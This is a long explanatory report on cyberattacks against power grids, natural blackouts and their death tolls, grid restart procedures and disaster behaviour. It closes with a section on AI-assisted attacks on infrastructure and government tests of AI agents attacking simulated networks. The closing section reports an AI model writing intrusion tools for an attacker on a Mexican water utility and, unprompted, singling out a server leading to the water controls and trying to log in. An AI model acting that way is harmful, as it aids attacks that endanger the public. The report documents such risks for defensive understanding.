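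Politicians and investigators described the danger differently. A Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. In July 2026 the UK and EU attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* also refers to 500,000 people losing electricity. CERT Polska's account supports a threat to heating, which was serious in such weather, but not a threat to electricity on that scale.

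It is less certain which Russian group was responsible. Two security companies had earlier blamed a different group from the one CERT Polska named, with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

NotPetya did much more economic damage than any of the attacks on power grids, although Sandworm spent only about six months preparing it. It arrived through a routine update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, began destroying data on 27 June 2017, and spread by itself to other computers. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could recover the data by paying.

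NotPetya caused a common-mode failure because otherwise unrelated banks, shops and ministries used the same accounting program. An expert whom Maschmeyer interviewed estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but the expert extrapolated this figure from the companies they had helped. NotPetya reached organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft.

NotPetya reduced Ukraine's national output in 2017 by about 0.5%, which is nearly two days' production and was worth less than $600 million. The US Department of Justice put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion, and CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. So although three-quarters of the targets were in Ukraine, most of the cost probably fell on other countries.

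One of the foreign victims was Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which then carried almost a fifth of the world's container trade. NotPetya disabled its booking system and stopped work at 17 of its 76 port terminals. Staff took orders by phone and private messaging and tracked containers on paper. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, and that its freight volume had fallen by only 20% in that time. Maersk put its losses at $250–300 million.

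Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on luck, as the journalist Andy Greenberg described in *Wired* in 2018. About 150 of Maersk's servers held records of who could use the network and what each person could access. Maersk needed these records before it could reconnect anything else. Each server held a copy of the others' data, so the company assumed at least one would always survive. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a local power cut. The Ghana office's connection to England was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew from Ghana to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

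The 150 copies protected Maersk against fires and broken disks, which seldom strike every office at once, but gave little protection against software that could reach every office through the same network. Keeping one copy permanently offline would have given Maersk the protection it got by chance from the power cut. Without the drive from Ghana, Maersk could still have rebuilt the records by hand, but that would have taken much longer than ten days.

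### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer attributes the poor results of most cyberattacks to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who gains more of one tends to lose some of the other two. Speed is how quickly an operation takes effect once it starts. Intensity is how many targets it harms and how badly. Control is how much influence the attacker has over the targeted computers and over what happens when they fail.

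Hackers work secretly and use machines that someone else designed. They need time to study each new system before they can make it do real harm. If they hurry, they make mistakes or give themselves away, and a victim that discovers them can throw them out. Breaking into more computers also raises the risk of discovery. Software that spreads by itself avoids some of this work, but its makers cannot foresee where it will go.

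A careful attacker can achieve intensity and control by going slowly. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, took about five years to develop. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's election commission in May 2014 had only two or three months to prepare. They disabled its computers for up to 20 hours but overlooked its backups, and the vote took place as planned.

The table gives the same measures for the later attacks. Preparation time runs from the first known intrusion or the start of development, so the true time may be longer.

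| Attack | Preparation | Affected | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| Substation near Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | 203 megawatts of supply | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Organisations in 65 countries | 10 days at Maersk |
| Ukrainian energy company, April 2022 | At least 2 months | None, according to officials | No outage |
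| Ukrainian substation, October 2022 | About 4 months | Not published | Not published |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | At least 7 months | About 24 million customers | 1–8 days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 3 weeks | No customers | No outage |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Possibly 9 months | No customers | No outage |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days | No customers | Brief stoppage inside the plant |

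NotPetya fits the theory well. It was quick to prepare and did enormous damage, but it hit Russian companies and led to American sanctions. Some observers think Sandworm meant to punish foreign firms for doing business in Ukraine, but Maschmeyer considers the worldwide spread an accident, and the damage in Russia supports that view.

Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, is the closest comparison to NotPetya. Launched in October 2017, it used largely the same code, modified so that it would not spread automatically. It took 12 months to develop and hit only about 200 targets. The trade-off may not fully explain these results. Many companies had strengthened their defences in the four months since NotPetya. Work on BadRabbit had also begun before NotPetya, so it may have taken longer because the hackers were working on both.

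The 2016 attack on the grid is weaker evidence for Maschmeyer's theory. Maschmeyer counts it as more intense than the 2015 attack because of the physical damage it could have done, but it caused a shorter blackout despite Sandworm's extra year of preparation. Maschmeyer attributes this to poor control. However, if an attack can count as intense when it fails, the theory is hard to disprove.

Most of the attacks since 2021 also fit Maschmeyer's argument. The hackers had only 11 days in the smaller Polish plant and stopped it only briefly. They may have spent nine months in the larger one, but security software caught them when they acted. The attack on Kyivstar is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. The hackers there needed about as long as those behind NotPetya, affected more than half the country, and kept the damage to one company. They could do this because 24 million people depended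 on Kyivstar's network. An attacker can harm everyone who depends on a single system without breaking into thousands of separate networks.

In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer adds that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and more urgent. They were badly suited to a sustained attack on a grid. By the repair formula, if power takes six hours to restore, holding it at half its normal level requires an effective attack every six hours. Sandworm needed a year to prepare its second blackout, so it would have had to work more than a thousand times faster, against operators who could leave the remote controls disconnected in the meantime. Maschmeyer expected the trade-off to remain because AI would help defenders as well as attackers.

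### Restraint, defence and missiles

Russia may have deliberately limited the harm from its cyberattacks, but restraint cannot explain their small effects in Ukraine after October 2022, when Russia was openly bombing the same grid. Before 2022, Russia had reasons to hold back, since a long blackout might have brought heavier sanctions or more Western weapons for Ukraine. Even then, the hackers of 2015 tried to delay repairs, and those of 2016 brought software that could damage equipment. Restraint may still matter outside Ukraine. Russia has not fired missiles at Polish power stations, but the hackers who attacked Poland's heating plants were trying to destroy what they could reach.

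A related idea is that the early attacks were a warning or a test. Maschmeyer objects that nobody agrees on whom Russia was warning or about what. A test would also be a poor use of an operation that took years to prepare, because it shows defenders what to look for. These are good objections to a test as the sole purpose, but they don't rule out that Sandworm wanted both to cause a blackout and to learn from it.

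The evidence for good defence is stronger. Ukrenergo restored power much faster in 2016 than the regional companies had in 2015, although the 2016 attack hit only one substation instead of dozens. American investigators came to Ukraine after the 2015 attack, and foreign governments and technology companies gave much more help from 2022. Defenders stopped the April 2022 attack and the attack on the large Polish heating plant before any customer lost service. Good defence is largely compatible with Maschmeyer's theory, since hackers would have little need to work slowly and secretly if nobody was trying to catch them. But the attack on Kyivstar shows that Ukraine's defences were still far from complete after almost two years of full-scale war.

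From 2022 Russia could also cut Ukraine's power with missiles, which was easier than hacking. A missile crew doesn't need months of hidden access to a substation, and can fire at it again the following week. Missiles also wreck equipment, whereas after the 2015 and 2016 hacks engineers could mostly restore power by closing switches. This is a good explanation of why cyberattacks added so little to Russia's campaign against the grid. It can't explain why cyberattacks had small effects in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, when Russia was not bombing power stations there, or in Poland, where a missile strike could have meant war with NATO.

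The difficulty of the attacks and the option of operating the grid manually explain most of what happened in the early blackouts. The availability of missiles probably matters more for the period after October 2022.

### How long a digital weapon stays useful

Once somebody finds a piece of malicious software, it usually loses value much faster than a missile design, which an army can use for years after the enemy has collected the wreckage. Investigators can copy the software and share its distinguishing features so that security programs elsewhere recognise it. The maker of the targeted product can fix the flaw, and other companies can check their own networks for the same intruders. An attacker who uses a rare method on one substation therefore risks being unable to use it on others.

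This loss of value depends on people installing the fixes. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a fix for one of the main flaws the malware used, but many companies had not installed it. The Ukrainian accounting firm whose updates spread NotPetya had not updated at least one of its servers since 2013.

The operational technology in power stations and factories changes even more slowly. Installing an update may mean stopping a turbine, and the owner has to be sure that the new software won't disrupt the process. Knake noted that many control systems used computers a generation old that weren't designed with security in mind and that owners couldn't update. Utilities also had little money to replace them.

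CERT Polska found similar neglect in 2025. Many of the damaged devices still had their factory passwords. Some controllers could check that new software was genuine, but none had this check switched on. The smaller heating plant was exposed through a private mobile data network that let unrelated sites connect to each other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland and probably in other countries. An attacker who relies on old passwords and careless settings doesn't need a secret flaw, so publishing the details of an attack helps only the owners who then change those passwords and settings.

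Attackers can also revise and reuse old software. Maschmeyer observed that, up to 2021, Sandworm had not reused the software from the Kyiv blackout. But in April 2022, more than five years after its first use, Ukraine's defenders found a new version of it.

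## Blackouts and disasters without an attacker

Storms and technical faults have caused much longer blackouts than any known cyberattack. Hurricane Maria left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for about eleven months from September 2017. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans, some of them for four days. On 28 April 2025 a rapid rise in voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal for up to 16 hours. Because no one was attacking, investigators could publish what had failed and researchers could count the deaths, both of which are much harder in a country at war.

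### Puerto Rico: months without power

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to the whole island. At the end of December, only about 55% of customers had electricity. American power companies usually ask other utilities to send crews after a hurricane, but Puerto Rico's public power company, which had gone bankrupt in July, at first hired a small contractor instead of asking mainland utilities for help. The company reconnected the last neighbourhoods in August 2018.

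For almost a year the government's count of deaths stood at 64. It included a death only if someone certified that the storm had caused it, which left out most people who died weeks later for lack of medical care. Researchers instead estimated excess deaths, the number of deaths above the number expected without the hurricane.

Journalists and researchers estimated excess deaths in several ways. BuzzFeed News (2021) projected weekly deaths from the 2015–19 trend and compared the projection with actual deaths. The *New York Times* used records from Puerto Rico's statistics bureau. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* compared death certificates with those from the same months a year earlier. George Washington University, which the Puerto Rican government commissioned in 2018, also adjusted for people who had left the island. Kishore and colleagues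 (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, asked 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths among their members.

| Estimate | Period after the storm | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed News | Six weeks | 961 |
| *New York Times* | Six weeks | 1,052 |
| Death certificates, compared with a year earlier | About six months | 1,650 |
| George Washington University | About five months | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) |
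| Kishore and colleagues | Just over three months | 4,645 (793–8,498) |

The household survey gives the highest estimate. It is also the least certain, because it rests on only 38 deaths after the storm, and its range includes all the other estimates. The survey is probably also the source of the claim, repeated in *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*, that official counts were up to 70 times too low.

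Much of the gap between 1,650 and 2,975 comes from emigration. Death certificates show 16,860 deaths in the earlier period and 18,510 in the later one, a difference of 1,650. George Washington University estimated that the population fell by about 8% in the months after the storm. If the population had been 8% smaller throughout the later period, and the people who left had the same death rate as those who stayed, about 15,500 deaths would have been normal and the excess would be about 3,000. This rough calculation overstates the effect, since people left gradually and were probably younger than average. But without adjusting for emigration, the university's estimate was less than half as large. The government adopted 2,975, which is the best of the five figures for the whole period.

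Most of these people did not die in the wind or the floods. Deaths from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, sepsis, chronic lung disease and high blood pressure each rose by more than 100. The households in Kishore's survey went without electricity for an average of 84 days and without water for 68 days before the end of the year. The households blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. Blocked roads and closed clinics also interrupted care, so nobody can say how many people would have lived if the power had stayed on.

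### Texas: four minutes below the limit

Early on 15 February 2021, cold weather was shutting down Texan power stations faster than ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, could replace their output. Texas could import only about 1,200 MW. Two neighbouring grid operators with strong links to the eastern United States imported nearly 13,000 MW between them.

The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, falls when demand exceeds supply. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets grid standards, reconstructs the night minute by minute. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered its first cuts, of 1,000 MW, at 1:20 a.m. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer. Generators with a capacity of about 17,000 MW, equal to more than a quarter of the state's output at that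 moment, were set to disconnect to protect themselves when it ran out. The frequency rose back above the limit after four minutes and 23 seconds, and by 2:00 ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW. The "four minutes and 37 seconds" in news reports such as ABC13's *Texas power grid was 4 minutes from catastrophic failure* is the time left on the timer.

The whole grid might not have collapsed even if the time had run out. The frequency fell to 59.304 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which the first automatic power cuts would have started. For those four minutes it was low enough to run down the generators' timers but not to trigger the cuts. If it had fallen a little further, the cuts might have saved the grid, though the sudden loss of a quarter of the supply could easily have overwhelmed them.

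Gas and power failures made each other worse. Gas-fired power stations need a steady supply from wells, processing plants and pipelines, many of which need electricity. Gas production in Texas fell to about 30% of its January level. When ERCOT ordered power cuts, local utilities cut off some gas facilities, because most of the facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers. That reduced the gas supply to power stations, which produced less electricity as a result.

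The weather itself contributed more to the crisis than this loop did. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58% of the drop in gas production across the region. Loss of power caused between a fifth and a quarter, and some of those power losses came from fallen lines. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed before ERCOT ordered any cuts. Frozen equipment at the power stations caused more outages than a lack of gas did.

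ERCOT had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody would lose power for long. But the cuts reached 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. Utilities had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and to reserve circuits carrying another quarter of demand for automatic cuts in case the frequency fell again. That left too few circuits to rotate. Ukraine's utilities managed rotation better in most regions, partly because they could plan their schedules a day ahead. In Texas, burst pipes and pumps without power also lowered water pressure, and officials told more than 14 million people to boil their drinking water.

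Texas officially counted 246 deaths linked to the winter storm. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 people died of extreme cold, 25 of existing illnesses made worse by events such as interrupted dialysis, 22 on icy roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, ten in fires and nine after falls. According to Texas DSHS's *Winter Storm-Related Deaths* (2021), the state health department learned of these deaths from doctors and other certifiers who linked them to the storm, or by matching public reports to death certificates. Both methods could easily miss some deaths, such as a heart attack in a freezing flat.

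BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths (range 426 to 978) in the week that ended on 20 February, using the same method as for Puerto Rico and leaving out deaths from COVID-19. It also found a marked rise in deaths from cardiovascular disease. The estimate covers the whole storm, including its effect on people who never lost power. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* comes closer to isolating the effect of the outages. In that study, 231 of 1,174 Texan nursing homes reported losing power or water, and their residents' death rate rose by 0.13 percentage points relative to homes that kept both. All the homes went through the storm, so the cold alone is a less likely explanation, although the homes that lost service were more often in the Dallas area than in Houston.

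### Spain and Portugal: collapse in 90 seconds

The Iberian blackout began on a mild, sunny day with plenty of generation. The problem was voltage, which grid operators control partly through reactive power. This is energy that flows back and forth between generators, lines and equipment without doing useful work. Voltage falls when generators absorb more reactive power and rises when they absorb less.

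In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage in Spain. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official European investigation, a transformer near Granada then disconnected at 12:32:57 because its voltage was too high, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. This disconnected more plants near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and then others across several regions. Spain lost more than 2,500 MW in about 80 seconds. By 12:33:24 the Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed.

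In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, automatic power cuts worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when frequency falls, but the first problem was rising voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of causes. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, because Spanish rules tied reactive power to the plants' output. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than they should have, and some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The blackout was a cascading failure with a common-mode element, since many separate plants controlled reactive power in the same way and so made the same problem worse.

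### How operators restart a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators therefore have to restart a dead grid from the few plants that can start alone, or from a neighbouring grid that is still running. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) defines the main parts of the process, which usually goes like this:

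1. Operators check which equipment is damaged and open switches to divide the grid into sections.
2. A black-start plant, often a hydroelectric station or a gas turbine with a battery or diesel engine, starts without outside power.
3. Operators energise a "cranking path", a route of lines and transformers from that plant to a larger one, which uses the power to start.
4. They connect customers in small blocks, so that demand never jumps by more than the running plants can handle. The result is an "island", a small grid working on its own.
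5. They match the frequency, voltage and timing of neighbouring islands before joining them, and then restart more plants and reconnect the remaining customers.

Spain used both approaches. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, records that the first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco at 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric stations began black starts in the first hour. Power Peak Digest reports eight working islands by 15:30. But operators failed to build islands in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead.

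Portugal had only two black-start plants. After failed attempts, one started at 16:11 and the other at 17:26, and a line from Spain sped up the work from 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). The recovery was very fast for a blackout affecting more than 50 million people, and it depended on almost all lines and power stations being undamaged.

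All this gets harder as backup power runs out. Operators need to speak to power stations and local network companies each time they add customers or join islands, because a mistake can black out an island again. During a blackout, phones, control links and substation switches run on batteries or generators, and many of the batteries last only hours. Once they are empty, workers have to travel to substations and operate equipment by hand, often without a reliable way to report back. In Spain and Portugal the transmission operators' own phones kept working, but voice systems failed at some local network companies and power stations. The European investigators recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public phone networks. The Spanish restart took about 15 and a half hours, so 24 hours would leave some margin after a similar failure but would not be enough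 if the grid were down for several days.

Fuel is a second limit. A gas-fired black-start plant may have no gas if the blackout has stopped the pipeline's compressors. All 28 black-start units in Texas in February 2021 used gas as their main fuel, and 82% of them had outages or other problems during the storm, according to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. If the grid had collapsed, operators would have had to restart it with plants that the cold was stopping. In December 2022, a storm further east caused outages at more than 150 black-start units, 119 of them gas-fired. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) recommends that operators set a minimum stock of backup fuel at or near plants that can burn it, and test whether those plants start on it. Plants that run out will need deliveries by lorry or barge, and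 a way to contact the supplier.

### Deaths and the length of a blackout

The Iberian blackout caused eight officially reported deaths, half of them from causes such as carbon monoxide poisoning and fire. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths beyond the official count. They trained a statistical model on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, season and the pandemic, and used it to predict deaths in the week of the blackout. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain, with a range of 28 to 300, on the day of the blackout and the next two days. More than half were among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear excess in Portugal.

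*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, an earlier study with a different model, found 84 and 83 excess deaths in Spain on the two following days. The close match is some reassurance about the models, though both studies used Spanish death records for the same few days. The estimate for the full week runs from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more, which is too wide a range to show whether some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

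The three cases differ enormously in deaths per head. The table uses figures from George Washington University for Puerto Rico, BuzzFeed News for Texas, and Konstantinoudis and Riou for Spain.

| Blackout | Longest loss of power | Excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | About 11 months | 2,975 | About 900 |
| Texas, 2021 | About 4 days | 702 | About 24 |
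| Spain, 2025 | About 16 hours | 167 | About 4 |

Longer blackouts killed more people, but duration cannot explain all of the difference. Maria also destroyed homes and roads, and the Texas outages came in freezing weather, while Spain's came on a spring day. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States was also short, but Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that found a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths, about ten times the relative increase in Spain. The death toll also depends on what else people lose along with the power. In Iraq in 1991, most of the estimated civilian deaths came after the bombing, when water and sewage systems had failed.

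### Panic, looting and help

After the Second World War, American sociologists began testing planners' frequent assumption that people in a disaster will panic or turn on each other. Charles Fritz, who had worked for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in Germany, led field studies at the University of Chicago in the early 1950s. The university's teams interviewed survivors of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes soon afterwards. In *Disasters and Mental Health* (1961), Fritz argued that shared danger brings people together for a time, because everyone can see what has gone wrong and has something useful to do about it.

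Enrico Quarantelli used interviews from the Chicago project for *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954). He defined panic as flight in which people think only of their own safety, and found it rare. It tended to occur when people believed they were about to be trapped, could still get out and would get no help. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes later helped to found the Disaster Research Center, which sends researchers to disaster sites. In *When Disaster Strikes* (1972), they wrote that residents usually stay calm, do much of the early rescue work themselves and seldom loot.

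The finding depends partly on the narrow definition. A family that buys all the bottled water it can carry isn't panicking in Quarantelli's sense, but if thousands of families do the same, shops soon run out of it.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, was a severe test because reports of murder and looting spread around the world. *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli, 2006) draws on interviews and observations by a Disaster Research Center team that arrived within weeks, as well as documents and many media reports. It describes people improvising to help others in all five settings studied: hotels, hospitals, neighbourhood groups, rescue teams and the government's joint field office. Eleven friends took boats and spent about two weeks rescuing neighbours. They lived on food from abandoned houses, called themselves the "Robin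 Hood Looters" and agreed not to carry weapons.

The three researchers concluded that helpful behaviour far outweighed antisocial behaviour. Their material shows that help was widespread and took many forms, but it cannot establish the ratio of helpful to antisocial acts. They did not sample residents at random or count harmful acts in the same way, and people who had helped may have been more willing to talk.

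Looting does happen, sometimes on a large scale. During a blackout in New York in July 1977, people looted or damaged about 1,600 shops and police arrested more than 3,000 people. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, looters emptied many of the shops on the Caribbean island of St Croix. Quarantelli, who studied that case, pointed to extreme inequality, existing petty crime and a police force that had stopped working. New York's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 brought little looting, so a blackout alone is not enough to cause it.

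Institutions can also fail people who are behaving well, and exaggerated fear of disorder can lead to deaths. In New Orleans the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave rescue work and stop looters while many people were still trapped. Days later police shot six unarmed civilians on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

Recovery is also unequal. Román and colleagues (2019) used satellite images of night lights to track the return of power in Puerto Rico, and found that 41% of rural municipalities had outages lasting more than 120 days, compared with 29% of urban ones. Within cities, poorer residents often waited longest. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* used data on people's movements, visits to shops and calls to a city helpline, and also found unequal effects within Harris County, which includes most of Houston.

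Most research on helping covers days or weeks, with supplies and rescuers arriving from outside, so it offers little evidence on whether neighbours keep sharing food when everyone is running out. Puerto Rico provides some evidence on a longer crisis. In the six months or so after Hurricane Maria, homicide accounted for 2.3% of deaths, and the shares of the major categories of death did not differ significantly from a year earlier. A large wave of killing would have shown up in those figures, but theft and non-fatal violence would not. Puerto Ricans also received federal aid, and many moved to the mainland.

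### Applying this evidence to attacks

Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can choose the transformer that is hardest to replace, kill repair crews on purpose, and wait until repairs are finished before striking again. Hurricane Irma did cut power to more than a million people in Puerto Rico two weeks before Maria hit, but the timing was a coincidence, and the crews who rebuilt the grid after Maria had eleven months without another major hurricane.

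Restarting a grid after an attack involves the same steps as after a fault, but an attacker who knew the restart plan could target the parts that the rest of the restart depends on. In Portugal, these were two power stations and a few lines from Spain. An attacker could also bring the grid down again halfway through the restart, when the islands are weakest and the batteries are running low. Neither Spain nor Texas faced such attacks, so their restoration times are closer to a best case than to a forecast for a grid under attack.

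The evidence on deaths is easier to transfer to attacks. Dialysis machines and oxygen concentrators stop working, and people die of cold, whatever caused the blackout. But an attacker can choose the season. The Spanish estimate comes from a blackout in mild weather and would probably be too low for one of the same length in January.

Cooperation seems to survive deliberate attack as well, at least for a time. Most Germans kept working under the bombing, and Ukrainians' opposition to concessions barely changed in the first winter of strikes on the grid. But people helping after a tornado don't expect another to hit the same street, whereas attackers sometimes strike the same place twice. Rescuers may then have to wait before they go in, which delays help for people trapped or injured by the first strike.

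## AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure up to late 2026

Hackers spent about 19 months working their way into Ukrainian power companies' systems before they blacked out parts of the country in December 2015. In early 2026, a commercial AI model did some of the same kind of work within hours inside a Mexican water utility's network. That attack never reached the water controls. In summer 2026, hackers disrupted American water systems and shut down a small British generator, but nobody has shown that AI helped cause either disruption. AI agents have achieved much more in tests on simulated networks than in any known attack on real infrastructure.

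### The water utility near Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. In late February the cybersecurity company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attacks. One intrusion was at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, and Gambit asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, to help examine it. *AI in the Breach* reports Dragos' analysis of more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

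The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and revise the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and present the results in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program, which it kept extending and correcting when parts failed. Dragos estimated that AI had cut the time needed to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours, but nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI for comparison.

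The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that linked the office computers to the operational technology. Without being told, it identified the server as a possible route to the water controls and a valuable target. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

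WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, who runs another security company, as saying that such tools were lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The Monterrey case supports this only for finding a target, because the attacker couldn't get past a password. That isn't very reassuring, since CERT Polska found that many energy-sector devices in Poland still had their factory passwords. But even after logging in, the Monterrey attacker would have had to work out how to disrupt the water supply.

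Dragos analysts wrote that current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that they had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. These statements deserve extra weight because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends monitoring in the same article, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

### American water systems and a British generator

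The first reports of attacks on American water systems came from Minnesota on 26 July 2026. Hackers got into more than 30 facilities there, and at least 11 other states reported similar intrusions, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The intrusions caused flooding and loss of water pressure, and some authorities told customers to boil their water. CISA later said that hackers had targeted more than 100 systems in July (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*), though only some of these were disrupted.

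Most or all of the attacks involved programmable logic controllers (small computers that run pumps and valves) that the utilities or their contractors had left reachable from the internet. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* lists manual operation among the consequences, so some utilities switched to running equipment by hand, as Ukraine's power companies did in 2015.

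The case for AI involvement rests mainly on a warning that five American agencies issued on 19 August. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of controllers at water, energy and manufacturing sites. But the agencies described this activity as probable reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They named no attacker, did not link the scripts to the July disruptions, and did not explain how they knew AI had written them.

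Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, thought the scripts were part of the same campaign, which she suspected was Iranian. If she is right, the July hackers may have had AI tools too, but their use of AI is only a supposition, since they didn't necessarily need it. Suspected Iranian hackers have studied American infrastructure and its controllers for years, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, and many of the controllers were poorly protected.

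Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a small British generator for four days. The *Telegraph* blamed hackers affiliated with Iran. The British government confirmed the incident but did not say who was responsible, which plant it was or how the hackers got in. A spokesperson said there was no risk to the wider energy system (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. Nobody has reported that the attackers used AI against the generator.

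The four-day shutdown was far longer than the six-hour blackout in Ukraine in 2015, but the British plant may have lost only a few hours of generation. The *Financial Times* described it as a peaker plant, which runs only when the grid needs extra power, and many such plants run for just a few hours a week. The site was also too small for its operator to have a legal duty to report cyber incidents, so other small plants may have had similar shutdowns that the public never heard about.

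### What AI agents can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-documented tests, using a simulated company network and a simulated industrial system. The company network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. In both tests, the AI agent starts with access to the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack alone.

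The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI's earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, and an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 published by the US standards agency NIST. The Claude Opus 5 result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in *It was in the system card* by the blogger onyxdigital.

| Model | Date published | Simulated network | Result |
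|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | Industrial | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Industrial | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Company | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Company | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | Company | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts |
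| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Company | Reached step 17 of 32 on average |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Company | Reached step 11 of 32 on average |

These scores are rough because each is based on only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The change on the industrial network is still striking, because it came within about a month and from a newer version of the same model. The earlier version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

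Newer models have done better still in tests that don't simulate infrastructure. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it published. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

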